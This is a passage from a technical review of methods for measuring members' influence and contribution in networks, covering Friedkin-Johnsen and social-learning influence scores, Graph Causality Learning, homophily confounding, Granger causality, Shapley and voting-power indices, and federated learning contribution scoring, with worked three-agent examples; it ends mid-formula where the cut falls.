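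*Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (Boudourides, 2026) contains the closest parallel to the average influence ranking. In its model, people average their neighbours' opinions but remain partly attached to their own initial ones. Boudourides fixes each member's opinion at 1 in turn, with everyone else starting at 0, and ranks members by the average long-run response of the others.

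On eight real and artificial networks, this ranking sometimes differed a lot from rankings by simple measures of a member's outgoing links. In a network of Twitter accounts from the US Congress, the account with the strongest outgoing links ranked 80th. But the ranking was very close to the one given by Katz centrality, which counts paths through the network and gives longer ones less weight, with rank correlations between 0.965 and 0.999 (1 means an identical order).

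If this holds more widely, fixing each member's belief in turn may add little to a good path-based measure when members differ only in their links and their openness to others. Kayaalp and Sayed's approach adds more when some members are much better informed than others, as in their network of eleven agents. An investigator then needs to know how informative each agent is as well as the weights. Boudourides assumes values for people's openness instead of estimating them, and warns that records of contact are only a proxy for influence on opinions.

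## Estimating influence from recorded beliefs

Outsiders can rarely fix a member's belief and observe the effect on the group. A researcher cannot, for example, make a social media user repeat the same opinion for years. An investigator who knows the weights and every agent's informativeness can calculate influence from the formulas instead, but outsiders seldom know those quantities. Kayaalp and Sayed therefore propose an algorithm called Graph Causality Learning, which estimates influence scores from a record of the beliefs that agents shared and a list of who listens to whom, without access to the agents' private observations.

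### The algorithm

Let yₖ(t) be the log-belief ratio that agent k shares in round t, after its Bayesian update and before any averaging. In a network without forgetting,

yₖ(t) = Σ(ℓ) w(ℓ→k) · yₗ(t−1) + xₖ(t)

An agent forms each belief it shares by adding its new evidence to a weighted average of the previous round's beliefs. An investigator who knows the weights can recover the new evidence by subtracting that average from the shared belief. For example, if the beliefs that reached a car have a weighted average of 2.9 on this scale and the car then shares 3.1, its latest reading contributed 0.2.

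With M + 1 recorded rounds, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Guess the true hypothesis by adding up all the agents' beliefs in the last round and choosing the hypothesis with the largest total.
2. Build the weights from the list of links. Kayaalp and Sayed suggest the averaging rule, under which an agent gives equal weight to everyone it listens to, including itself if it uses its own belief.
3. Estimate each agent's informativeness as its average new evidence, d̂ₖ = (1/M) Σ(t) [ yₖ(t) − Σ(ℓ) ŵ(ℓ→k) · yₗ(t−1) ], where ŵ stands for the assumed weights.
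4. Insert the weights and the estimates into the network formulas.

If agents forget, the third step discounts the earlier beliefs accordingly. The method adapts an algorithm by Shumovskaia and colleagues that also estimates the weights from the beliefs. Shumovskaia and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm may perform poorly in real networks, where people don't follow the model closely. Kayaalp and Sayed instead assume the weights based on the links.

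### More rounds do not correct wrong weights

Kayaalp and Sayed prove that the expected error of an estimated score is of order 1/√M, the usual rate for an average over M rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the error. A single reading from one of the weak road sensors gives a log-likelihood ratio with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging 100 readings gives a standard error of 0.05, and averaging 10,000 gives 0.005.

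The bound holds only if the error in the assumed weights also shrinks as the record gets longer. For a group without forgetting, the proof requires this error to shrink faster than M^(−3/2), so with a hundred times as many rounds, the weights would have to be more than a thousand times as accurate. But an error that shrinks like 1/√M would be enough, because the true and assumed weights both sum to one. The part of the log-belief ratio that all agents share therefore cancels out, and the remaining bias is proportional to the weight error.

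But weights built from a list of links do not improve with more rounds. In the three-agent example with a server, every agent hears all three beliefs, so the averaging rule gives each a weight of one third. The table shows the result after an unlimited number of rounds.

| Agent | True weight | True informativeness | Estimated informativeness | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
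| A | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The estimates of informativeness are only 0.04 too low, but the ranking is reversed, because the scores also depend directly on the weights.

Kayaalp and Sayed tested the algorithm on their simulated network of eleven agents with a forgetting fraction of 0.1. The average error over ten runs fell as the number of rounds increased. However, the simulated agents weighted their neighbours by the averaging rule, so the test only shows how the algorithm performs when the assumed weights are exactly right.

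### When the group is wrong

The algorithm treats the group's final verdict as the truth. If every camera on a wet road mistakes water for ice, the recorded beliefs look just like those of a group that has correctly identified ice, and the estimates of informativeness are positive.

If the group is certain of a falsehood, the scores still have a meaning when there are only two hypotheses, because any belief the verdict loses goes to the truth. A score of 0.4 then means that the group's belief in the truth would rise from 0 to 0.4 if the member reported even odds forever. The score measures the member's power to move the group away from its verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. With three or more hypotheses, some of the lost belief may go to other falsehoods.

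Sometimes the recorded beliefs reveal an error. Suppose agent A in the three-agent example is already stuck, unknown to the investigator, and always reports a belief of 0.1 in the truth. The group's belief in the falsehood settles at 0.87, so the investigator takes the falsehood for the truth. Even with the correct weights, the estimated informativeness is then 0.28 for A, −0.2 for B and −0.4 for C, so the stuck agent appears to be the only one with good data. But a Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot be negative, so the negative values show that the model or the presumed truth is wrong.

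A's estimated uniform-belief score is 0.57, above the maximum of 0.5 for two hypotheses. If A reported even odds instead, the group's belief in the falsehood would fall from 0.87 to 0.43, a drop of 0.44. The formula gives 0.57 because it subtracts 0.43 from 1, as if the group had been certain of the falsehood.

Forgetting makes a wrong guess more likely. When agents forget, their beliefs never stop fluctuating, so those beliefs may favour a falsehood in the last round no matter how long the record is. The proof of the error bound therefore also assumes that the forgetting fraction is small.

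### Shared data in the simulation

When Kayaalp and Sayed varied the correlation between the observations of agents 6 and 11 in a simulated network, the agents' scores stayed constant but the correlation between their beliefs changed. That change is hard to explain because agent 6 has no informative data in the published settings. Its log-likelihood ratio is therefore always zero, and its observations cannot affect any agent's belief. Either agent 6 probably had informative data in the simulation, or other agents' observations were correlated as well.

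Correlation between agents within a round does not bias the estimated informativeness either, because the third step is a simple average. But the theory requires observations to be independent between rounds and to keep the same distribution, which is unlikely for people who post about a volatile market.

### Twenty Twitter accounts

Kayaalp and Sayed used the algorithm in their study of twenty Twitter users. About 24% of the possible follower links between these users existed. User 1 was Elon Musk, who had 140 million followers at the time. User 2, whom Musk followed, had 1,167.

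The researchers collected the users' posts from January 2017 to May 2022 that contained words such as "bitcoin" or "coin". A language model scored the sentiment of each post from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated the score as the user's belief that Bitcoin is good or useful rather than bad or harmful. Each day counted as one round, but they do not say how they handled days when a user posted nothing. They took the weights from the averaging rule and assumed no forgetting.

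User 1 ranked first in CausalRank and had a strong estimated influence on every other user. User 14 strongly influenced User 2, even though User 2 did not follow User 14. Kayaalp and Sayed suggest that User 14 may have done so through User 1, whom User 14 also strongly influenced.

No one knows these users' true influence, the weights they give each other or how much they learn outside Twitter. The researchers checked only that the method picked out the member who was already obviously the most influential, and a ranking by number of followers could pass that check too. They also tried to set up controlled experiments with language models, where they could have intervened directly, but found the models' built-in biases too strong for a reliable test.

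### What the algorithm measures when beliefs have no trend

In the model without forgetting, log-belief ratios keep growing. Sentiment scores can't, because there is a limit to how positive a post can be. If the scores fluctuate around a stable level, the algorithm's result reduces to a comparison of averages.

Let sₖ be the average log-belief ratio of account k over the whole record, and let nₖ be the weighted average of s over the accounts that k listens to. The third step of the algorithm then gives

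d̂ₖ = sₖ − nₖ

An account's estimated informativeness is simply how much more it favours the presumed truth than the accounts it listens to. When the investigator fixes account m's belief at even odds, the network formula requires every other account's limit λₖ to satisfy

λₖ = Σ(ℓ≠m) ŵ(ℓ→k) · (λₗ + d̂ₗ)

The solution is λₖ = nₖ − sₘ. With this value, each bracket equals sₗ − sₘ, and the weighted average of these differences is nₖ − sₘ again. The estimated uniform-belief score is therefore

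C(m→k) = 1 / (1 + e^(nₖ − sₘ))

All the longer paths through the network have cancelled out. The accounts rank in the same order of influence over every k, based only on how strongly their own posts favour the presumed truth. An account with one follower gets the same score as an account that everyone follows if their posts are equally positive. If all twenty accounts are equally positive, perhaps because they read the same news, every pair gets the maximum score of 0.5, which would normally mean that each account fully controls the others.

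The exact estimate also includes a term for the change between the first and last day. Even if an account's sentiment score went from 0.01 to 0.99 over this period, the term would add less than 0.005 per day. This matters little unless opinions take a very long time to cross the network.

The published results fit this pattern. User 1 strongly influences everyone, User 14 strongly influences both User 1 and User 2, and User 2 has little influence on User 1. The results would also fit real influence that spreads through the network. Comparing the ranking with the users' average sentiment would help distinguish the two explanations, but Kayaalp and Sayed don't report this comparison. Without it, the study is weak evidence that the algorithm can find influential people.

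### Influence or similarity

People tend to form ties with others like them, which researchers call homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, use two friends, Ian and Joey, to show why this makes influence hard to identify. Joey jumps off a bridge, and then Ian does too. Ian may have copied Joey, or both may have jumped because they are thrill-seekers who became friends through a shared love of roller coasters. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian on the bridge if Ian copied him, but not if they are only similar.

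Shalizi and Thomas prove that records of ties and behaviour cannot separate these explanations if the shared trait is hidden and affects both. Joey's past behaviour gives information about Joey's trait. Because the two are friends, it also gives information about Ian's trait, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's even if Joey has no influence on Ian. Longer records do not remove the problem, nor does assuming that all the relationships between variables are linear.

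Some researchers had hoped to detect influence from one-sided friendships. They reasoned that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey does not name Ian, Joey's behaviour should predict Ian's better than the reverse. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who did not influence each other. In about 77% of the runs, the estimates still differed in the direction that would suggest influence.

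*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with ties often also share an environment, and that measuring every relevant trait is expensive and usually impossible. Shared traits and shared environments probably both affect the Twitter data, since people who are enthusiastic about Bitcoin are likely to follow each other and a price rise reaches all of them.

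Graph Causality Learning avoids the problem by assuming that every follower link carries influence and that the averaging rule gives its strength. If the network is strongly connected and the agents' informativeness is finite, the formula gives every pair a positive score. The algorithm therefore cannot distinguish people who are influenced by the accounts they follow from people who only resemble them.

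Shalizi and Thomas suggest a test that ignores the ties. The investigator repeatedly splits the population into two random halves and checks whether the past behaviour of one half helps predict the present behaviour of the other. Past behaviour should help, on average over many splits, only if there is influence. The test may be too weak to be practical, and it fails if one person's hidden trait affects another's behaviour directly.

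### Estimating the links with Granger causality

The equation for shared beliefs is a vector autoregression, a standard model in which each series depends on the past of all the series. The Granger test of whether one series helps to predict another then estimates the weight between them and checks whether it differs from zero. Unlike Graph Causality Learning, the test can show that a user ignores an account they follow, but it requires the investigator to assume that the record includes everything that affects more than one of the series.

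*From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) illustrates this assumption with breathing, which affects both heart rate and blood pressure. If only heart rate and blood pressure are recorded, one may help predict the other, although in this example changing either would not change the other. For Bitcoin posts, a market boom that lasts for months could be a similar unrecorded common cause.

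A hidden intermediary causes a milder error. If one user influences another only through a third whose posts are missing, the test correctly detects influence but wrongly indicates that it is direct.

How often the records are taken also matters. Elvira notes that recording a process only every mth step can change which links appear. If an opinion passes from one user to a second and on to a third within a day, daily data may show a link from the first to the third. Graph Causality Learning has the same difficulty because it assumes one day is one round of exchange.

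Comparing records from different settings does not always expose a hidden cause, because the associations that cause creates can be as stable across settings as real links. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) makes this point and proposes a method, GRACE, that uses the changes interventions make to particular links while the hidden influences stay the same. GRACE recovered links more accurately than earlier methods on synthetic and real data. It requires records that include interventions, but the investigator does not have to know which links the interventions changed.

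### Modelling what would have happened

Smith, Kao and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic detection of influential actors in disinformation networks*, define an account's impact through potential outcomes, meaning what would happen with and without a given treatment. The treatment here is the account's participation in spreading a story. Its impact is the average number of extra tweets about the story per account in the network:

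impact of j = (1/N) Σ(i) [ Yᵢ(j takes part) − Yᵢ(j does not) ]

where N is the number of accounts and Yᵢ is the number of tweets from account i. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so a statistical model has to supply the other. In their model, an account tweets more if it is itself a source or if the story reaches it through other accounts, and the effect fades with each step. The model also adjusts for popularity and for membership in communities, which the researchers infer from the pattern of retweets.

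They applied the method to unsubstantiated financial allegations against Emmanuel Macron during the 2017 French presidential election. The account @Pamela_Moore13 had an estimated impact of 1.65 tweets per account, the highest of the six accounts they compared in detail. An anonymised account with a similar number of tweets and a higher PageRank had an estimated impact of 0.41. Twitter and US congressional investigators had independently identified @Pamela_Moore13 as an account of Russia's Internet Research Agency. Their identification confirms that the method singled out a relevant account, but it doesn't confirm that the account caused the estimated number of tweets.

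The method assumes that, after adjustment for the measured characteristics, neither the choice of sources nor the pattern of ties is related to how much people would tweet. The inferred communities are meant as proxies for hidden similarities. Shalizi and Thomas had already concluded that this remedy may reduce the confounding but generally does not remove it. Compared with Graph Causality Learning, the approach can use data on ordinary behaviour and makes some adjustment for similarity. But it measures influence on the volume of tweets, so it does not show whether an account moves a group towards or away from the truth.

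In *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data* (2026), Liu examines what researchers gain and lose by treating the observed ties as given. The example is a service in Uganda that lets residents text local officials. The data cover 3,018 residents of 16 villages, 135 of whom adopted the service. Community leaders have almost twice as many ties as other residents. If researchers take the ties as given, they can estimate the effect of having two friends who use the service, but only for people with at least two ties. These people are older and more often leaders.

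Liu instead averages over the networks that could have formed among people with the same measured characteristics. This gives an effect for the whole population, including poorly connected people, but it requires a stronger assumption, that the measured characteristics account for everything that shapes both ties and political participation. Taking the ties as given handles some hidden traits better, because the ties carry information about those traits. As a compromise, Liu infers each person's hidden position in the network from the observed ties and adjusts for it. Liu's argument for this adjustment relies on large groups, and Liu does not prove it.

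### Using random assignment

Randomised experiments can in principle remove hidden causes because they assign the treatment at random. Kayaalp and Sayed accept this but consider such experiments impractical in many real networks. Researchers can sometimes use assignments that someone else has already made.

In *Estimating Social Effects with Randomized and Observational Network Data*, Chan, Estrada and colleagues (2026) study high school students in Hong Kong whose teachers assigned them seats. Students then chose study partners, partly based on where they sat. The researchers found that study partners substantially improved each other's mathematics scores. They don't have to assume that students choose partners at random, but they do assume that assigned seatmates have no effect of their own. A noisy seatmate who distracts a student would violate this assumption.

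*Estimating Peer Influence in Multilayer Networks* (2026) looks for adolescents who strongly influence others, without using random assignment. It estimates friends' influence on an adolescent from the characteristics of the friends' classmates who are not also the adolescent's classmates. These classmates may affect the adolescent through the friends. The method assumes that they have no other connection with the adolescent's behaviour. This assumption could fail if, for instance, similar families choose the same schools.

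## Removing a member, sharing credit and counting pivotal votes

The most familiar way to test a member's importance is to remove that member and see how the group performs. Unplugging a sensor, for example, is simpler than feeding the group a constant belief in its place, and the investigator doesn't have to choose that belief. But the two tests can give opposite results. In the three-agent group, agent A has the highest influence score, yet the group learns faster without it.

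### Leaving an agent out

Suppose A leaves and the fusion centre rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, giving B 0.6 and C 0.4. B and C can each tell the truth from the false hypothesis, so by the convergence theorem that Kayaalp and Sayed use as their baseline, the group's belief in the truth still goes to one. The same happens if B or C leaves instead. Removing any one agent therefore has no effect on the long-run belief, although the influence scores of A, B and C are 0.43, 0.39 and 0.37. The difference arises because an absent agent only stops adding evidence, while an agent whose belief is fixed also erases some of the group's evidence in every round.

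Removing an agent has a long-run effect only if no other agent can replace it. On the icy road, neither the camera car nor the thermometer car can identify ice alone. If either car leaves, the other ends with a belief of 0.5 in the truth, so each removal lowers that belief by 0.5. The influence scores are slightly higher, at 0.58 for the thermometer car and 0.53 for the camera car, because a car whose belief is fixed also stops the other from fully ruling out the hypothesis it could rule out alone.

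An investigator can tell A, B and C apart by removing each in turn and measuring the speed of learning, which is the average rise in the log-belief ratio per round. *Distributed Probabilistic Bisection Search using Social Learning* (2016), which studies a related model, predicts that learning is fastest when the agents with low error rates are the most central. The three-agent group has the opposite arrangement, with the largest weight on the least informative agent.

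The full group learns at 0.19 per round. Without A, the speed is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.28. It is 0.186 without B and 0.138 without C. If v₋ₘ is the speed of the group without agent m, then m's presence changes the speed by

πₘ(dₘ − v₋ₘ)

An agent speeds up the group only if it is more informative than the weighted average of the others. A's informativeness is 0.1 and the weighted average of the other two is 0.28, so A slows the group by 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09.

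The influence score also depends on the speed v₋ₘ, because the limit with agent m's belief fixed at even odds is v₋ₘ times (1 − πₘ)/πₘ, where πₘ is the agent's weight. The effect of removing the agent depends instead on how v₋ₘ compares with the agent's own informativeness.

The result of a removal also depends on what happens to the removed agent's weight. If the fusion centre replaces A's belief with its own previous belief, as it does for a silent agent, the weights of B and C stay at 0.3 and 0.2. The group then learns at a rate of only 0.14, so losing A slows it down. Keeping A slows the group only if A's weight would otherwise go to better-informed agents.

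### Dividing the speed with the Shapley value

Removal compares the full group only with groups that are one member smaller, which can hide what members contribute when they can replace each other. Removing any one of A, B and C leaves the long-run belief at one, but removing all three leaves it at its starting value of 0.5. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes every possible subgroup into account. Let v(S) be the result that a subgroup S achieves on its own. For a group of n agents, the Shapley value of agent m is

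φₘ = Σ(S) [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {m}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subgroups without m, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of agents in S. Equivalently, the agents join one at a time in a random order, and φₘ is the average change in the result when m joins.

When v measures the speed of learning, the fusion centre rescales the weights for each subgroup, and a group with no agents learns nothing.

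| Subgroup | Speed of learning |
|---|---|
| A | 0.100 |
| B | 0.200 |
| C | 0.400 |
| A and B | 0.138 |
| A and C | 0.186 |
| B and C | 0.280 |
| A, B and C | 0.190 |

A, B and C can join in six possible orders. A joins first in two of them and adds 0.1 to the speed each time. When A joins after B alone, the speed falls by 0.0625, and after C alone it falls by 0.214. In the last two orders, A joins after both and lowers the speed by 0.09. A's average effect over the six orders is about −0.04. The same calculation gives 0.05 for B and 0.18 for C. The three values add up to 0.19, the speed of the full group.

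The Shapley value is the only method of dividing a result among agents that always satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total (efficiency). Two agents that make the same difference to every subgroup get equal shares (symmetry). An agent that never makes a difference gets nothing (the null player condition). An agent's share of the sum of two results is the sum of its shares of each (linearity). If the result is the gain in long-run belief from 0.5 to 1, each of the three agents gets a third, or about 0.17.

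When the outcome is speed and the weights are rescaled, an agent with no useful observations takes weight from the others. Its Shapley value is therefore negative, so it is not a null player. If the fusion centre instead uses its own belief in place of a missing agent's, each agent adds the same amount whichever subgroup it joins, and its Shapley value equals the evidence it supplies. The agents' values are then 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08.

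Either way, the order is C, B, A, the reverse of the order by influence score. The two orders conflict because the fusion centre gives the most weight to its worst-informed member. With equal weights, C has both the highest influence score and the highest Shapley value.

### Speed is not accuracy

A's value is negative because the group learns faster without it, but removing A can also make the group more likely to be wrong. If the readings are Gaussian with variance one and independent between agents, the model gives a group starting from even odds a 96.0% chance of favouring the truth after ten rounds. The chance is 95.5% without A and 92.1% for C alone, although C alone learns more than twice as fast as the full group. A's evidence is weak, but its errors are independent of the others' and partly cancel them out. With A present, the average step falls from 0.28 to 0.19, but the standard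 deviation of a step falls further, from 0.52 to 0.34.

If v(S) is this chance of a correct verdict, and a group with no agents guesses at random, the Shapley values are 0.10 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.21 for C. The order is the same as before, but A's value is now positive. Whether the group should keep A therefore depends on whether it needs confidence or correct verdicts.

Kayaalp and colleagues write that Shapley values and similar measures can fail to separate causal influence from correlation. The warning applies if an investigator estimates v from records in which agents happened to be absent, since their absence may have had the same cause as the group's poor result. It does not apply to the calculation above, because running a group without A is also an intervention, though a different one from fixing A's belief.

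A more practical drawback is that the number of subgroups doubles with each added agent. Three agents form eight subgroups, counting the empty one, but twelve form 4,096 and twenty form more than a million. When v has a simple formula, as it does here, each subgroup needs only a quick calculation. Otherwise the investigator has to run each subgroup separately. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) note in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that, in teams of language models, a rerun may also change what later agents read.

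### Counting pivotal votes

Suppose the three agents vote yes or no on a proposal instead of pooling beliefs. The proposal passes if the yes votes have more than half of the total weight. A voter is pivotal if changing its vote would change the result. The Banzhaf index counts how often each voter is pivotal.

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a proposal passes only if A and at least one other agent support it. The winning coalitions are A and B, A and C, and all three together. A is pivotal in all of them, B only in the first and C only in the second, so the counts are 3, 1 and 1. The other two agents can vote in four ways, so dividing each count by four gives the probability that an agent is pivotal, which is 0.75 for A and 0.25 each for B and C. These probabilities add up to 1.25. Many users of the index instead divide each count by the sum of the counts, which gives shares of 60%, 20%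 and 20%.

Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed the Shapley–Shubik index in 1954. It is the Shapley value of a vote, with v equal to 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one. The voters join in a random order, and the pivotal voter is the one who turns a losing coalition into a winning one. A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the index is two thirds for A and one sixth each for B and C. The voters' values always add up to one.

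The two indices make different assumptions about how the others vote. The Banzhaf index treats every combination of their votes as equally likely. The Shapley–Shubik index corresponds to voters who share one chance of voting yes, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, so their votes tend to agree. A's vote is pivotal unless B and C both vote no, which happens a quarter of the time under the Banzhaf assumption and a third of the time under the Shapley–Shubik assumption.

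Neither assumption suits agents that observe the same road. If the proposal is to accept the true hypothesis and each agent votes according to one Gaussian reading, A votes correctly 59% of the time, B 62% and C 67%. A is then pivotal with probability 0.88, B with 0.19 and C with 0.22. After many rounds of sharing beliefs, all three are nearly certain of the truth and vote yes. B and C are then almost never pivotal. A almost always is, because B and C together have exactly half of the weight and cannot pass the proposal without A.

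Voting power is useful for studying an institution's rules before anyone knows what it will vote on, which is why both indices ignore the quality of the voters' judgement. They also ignore how confident each voter is, so they are poor substitutes for the influence score in a group that pools beliefs. Both indices can change sharply after a small change in the weights. If A's weight rises to 0.51, A decides every vote alone, but if it falls to 0.49, any two agents can outvote the third and all three have equal power. A's influence score stays at 0.43 in both cases if B and C keep their relative weights.

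The number of steps needed to count every combination of votes doubles with each extra voter, but faster methods exist when the voting weights are small whole numbers.

### Cutting a link and feeding it noise

The measures so far change or remove an agent. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) instead measure the strength of a single causal link. To measure the link from X to Y, they cut it and feed Y a random value drawn from X's usual distribution, independently of X's actual value. The link's strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distributions of all the variables before and after the cut.

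Their example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more likely to ask for it. Cutting the link between a person's decision to get vaccinated and their infection corresponds to giving the same number of doses to people at random. The strength of the link is how much this changes the pattern of infections. In a network of cars, the equivalent would be to replace one car's reports with reports that are typical of that car but unrelated to the current state of the road. The car would still observe and update its belief. Fixing the car's belief instead cuts the links into the car and leaves the outgoing link intact.

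Janzing and colleagues chose this definition to satisfy several conditions. If X is the only cause of Y, the strength of the link from X to Y must equal their mutual information, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The strength must not depend on the causes of X, unless they also affect Y directly. If a link has zero strength, the causal model must still fit the data without it.

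The last condition rules out the average causal effect, the kind of measure on which the influence score is based. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and the second switch is up half the time at random. The lamp has a one-half chance of being on whichever way the first switch is set, so that switch's average effect is zero, even though flipping it always changes the lamp. The influence score does not have this problem in the EPFL model, because the agents' evidence adds up on the scale of log-belief ratios, but it could in a group whose members interpret each other's reports in more complicated ways.

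When the causes are independent of each other, the strength of a link is the mutual information between cause and effect given the other causes. In the weighted vote, if each agent votes yes or no with equal probability, this is one bit when the other votes make the agent pivotal and zero otherwise. Averaged over the other votes, the strength is 0.75 bits for A's link to the result and 0.25 bits each for B's and C's, the same numbers as their Banzhaf probabilities. The measure does not work as well for the beliefs themselves. The fusion centre calculates its average without adding noise, so with continuous readings such as the Gaussian ones, each link has infinite strength.

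The joint strength of several links need not equal the sum of their separate strengths. In the vote, the separate strengths sum to 1.25 bits, but cutting all three links at once gives 0.95 bits. The joint strength can also be larger than the sum. If three voters with equal weights always agree, replacing one vote with noise does not change the result, because the other two still decide it. Each link therefore has zero strength, but cutting two at once does change the result. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) points out that Janzing and colleagues did not intend their measure to divide contributions.

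Link strength also differs from the influence score because it depends on how much the cause normally varies. Janzing and colleagues distinguish factual influence, which reflects the values a variable actually takes, from potential influence, which includes values that rarely or never occur. They prefer to measure factual influence because data provide little information about the effects of rare values. Once the three agents are certain of the truth, they all vote the same way every time. A's typical vote is then the same as its actual vote, so swapping them changes nothing and the strength is zero. A's influence score is still 0.43, because it measures what would happen if A started behaving as it never normally does. This makes the score more useful to an engineer who worries about a sensor failing.

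The table compares the measures for the three-agent group. The removal and Shapley values assume rescaled weights, and the link strength values assume random votes.

| Measure | What changes | Outcome | A, B, C | Do the scores add up to the total? | Cost for n agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | One agent always reports even odds | Long-run belief in the truth | 0.43, 0.39, 0.37 | No | n formulas or reruns |
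| Removal | One agent leaves | Speed of learning | −0.09, 0.004, 0.05 | No | n reruns and one run of the full group |
| Shapley value | Agents join in every order | Speed of learning | −0.04, 0.05, 0.18 | Yes | 2ⁿ subgroups |
| Banzhaf probability | One agent changes its vote | Result of a vote | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | No | Up to 2ⁿ combinations of votes |
| Shapley–Shubik index | Voters join in every order | Result of a vote | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | Yes | Up to 2ⁿ combinations of votes |
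| Link strength | Noise replaces one agent's vote | Joint distribution of votes and result, in bits | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | No | One comparison per link, over up to 2ⁿ combinations of votes |

### Scoring clients in federated learning

In federated learning, researchers use Shapley values to decide how much to pay the participants, called clients, and to find those whose data are useless or harmful. Here v(S) is usually the test accuracy of a model trained by the clients in S.

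An exact calculation would require training a separate model for every subgroup. A common shortcut is to train one model with everyone and, in each round, test models built from different subgroups' updates. Many methods also sample subgroups or joining orders instead of trying them all. For example, *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes a sampling method that needs only the server's test data and the model weights that clients already send.

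Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Heroes*, reduce the computation further by grouping clients with similar updates. They estimate a Shapley value for each cluster, then divide it among the members according to how well their updates match the direction that would improve the model on the server's validation data. Clients whose updates point the wrong way get no credit. On a dataset of chest X-rays, the method took less than fifteen seconds, while a standard sampling method took over five hours. Its ranking of clients had a correlation above 0.93 with the exact Shapley values.

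But the division within clusters does not follow the Shapley formula. It is designed to exaggerate differences, and at the paper's settings an outstanding client receives 148 times the reward of an average one. A high rank correlation shows only that the clients are in nearly the right order, which is not enough if the scores determine payments. Two of the four authors work at FLock.io, a company in the field.

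Many systems protect privacy with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server cannot test subgroups. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Leave-One-Out* that each client can still use its own update to calculate how the full model performs without that update and how the initial model performs with only that update added. Their Fair-Private score averages the client's effect in these two cases and rescales the results to add up to the total. In tests with nine clients on four image datasets, the score's rank correlation with the true Shapley values was between 0.83 and 0.98, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for removal alone.

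For the speed of the three-agent group, this score is 0.003 for A, 0.058 for B and 0.129 for C. The order matches the Shapley values, but A's contribution is no longer negative. A adds 0.1 to the speed of an empty group, which slightly outweighs the 0.09 by which it slows the full group.

Since clients calculate these scores themselves, they can lie. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues therefore propose a second score, Everybody-Else, which relies only on what the other clients report. This score can credit a client that contributes nothing. In one of their examples, clients B and C add 1 and 2 to any group and A adds nothing, yet A scores 0.75 out of a total of 3.

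Jaramillo Velez and colleagues describe the score as manipulation-resistant because clients cannot directly change their own scores, though they acknowledge that a client could lower the others'. But the scores are rescaled to a fixed total, so a client that lowers the others' scores by misreporting raises its own. If A in this example reports zero for both of its measurements, its score doubles to 1.5, while B's falls from 1 to 0.5 and C's from 1.25 to 1. A then has the highest score, although it contributes nothing. The researchers suggest screening reports for anomalies or using medians, which might prevent this.

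Client scores also depend on the chosen outcome. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored clients for their contribution to a model's accuracy, its equal treatment of different groups of people, and its resistance to random noise and deliberate attacks. The accuracy scores had little relation to the others. Pejo reports that the rank correlations were below 0.1 in magnitude with a few exceptions, but 11 of the 32 results are exceptions, the strongest being −0.39. All 11 come from experiments with only four clients, where rank correlations are unreliable.

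*On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) found that contribution scores can also change substantially when the server combines updates using methods designed to cope with varied or unreliable clients. Similarly, in the three-agent group, A's Shapley value is −0.04 or 0.05 depending on how the fusion centre handles a missing agent.

Some systems use the scores to set the clients' weights, not just their payments. Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, estimate each client's Shapley value in every round, based on how closely the updates match one that the server calculates from its own validation data. They add up the values over time, replace negative totals with zero and use the results as weights. In tests with 100 clients, of which 20 or 50 trained on deliberately wrong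 labels, their method had the highest final accuracy of those they compared.

Such a rule gives members with more credit more influence over the group's decision. If the fusion centre applied it once to the Shapley values for speed, A's weight would fall to zero, B's would be 0.23 and C's 0.77. The group would learn at 0.35 per round instead of 0.19. But its chance of a wrong verdict after ten rounds would rise from 4.0% to 5.6%, because the other members would cancel out less of C's error. C's influence score would rise from 0.37 to 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5, so the group could do very little to correct its verdict if C, its best sensor, got stuck.

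## Intervening on actions, and dividing responsibility

Members of a group often act as well as exchange beliefs. A car that brakes on an icy road may cause the car behind it to brake, even if neither sends a report. To measure this influence, researchers change what an agent does and record how the other agents' actions or the group's results change.

### Rewarding agents for influence

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a bonus whenever their actions shifted what other agents were likely to do. If agent k takes action aₖ in situation s, its bonus is

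cₖ = Σ(j≠k) D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, s) ‖ Σ(a′) p(a′ | s) · p(aⱼ | a′, s) ]

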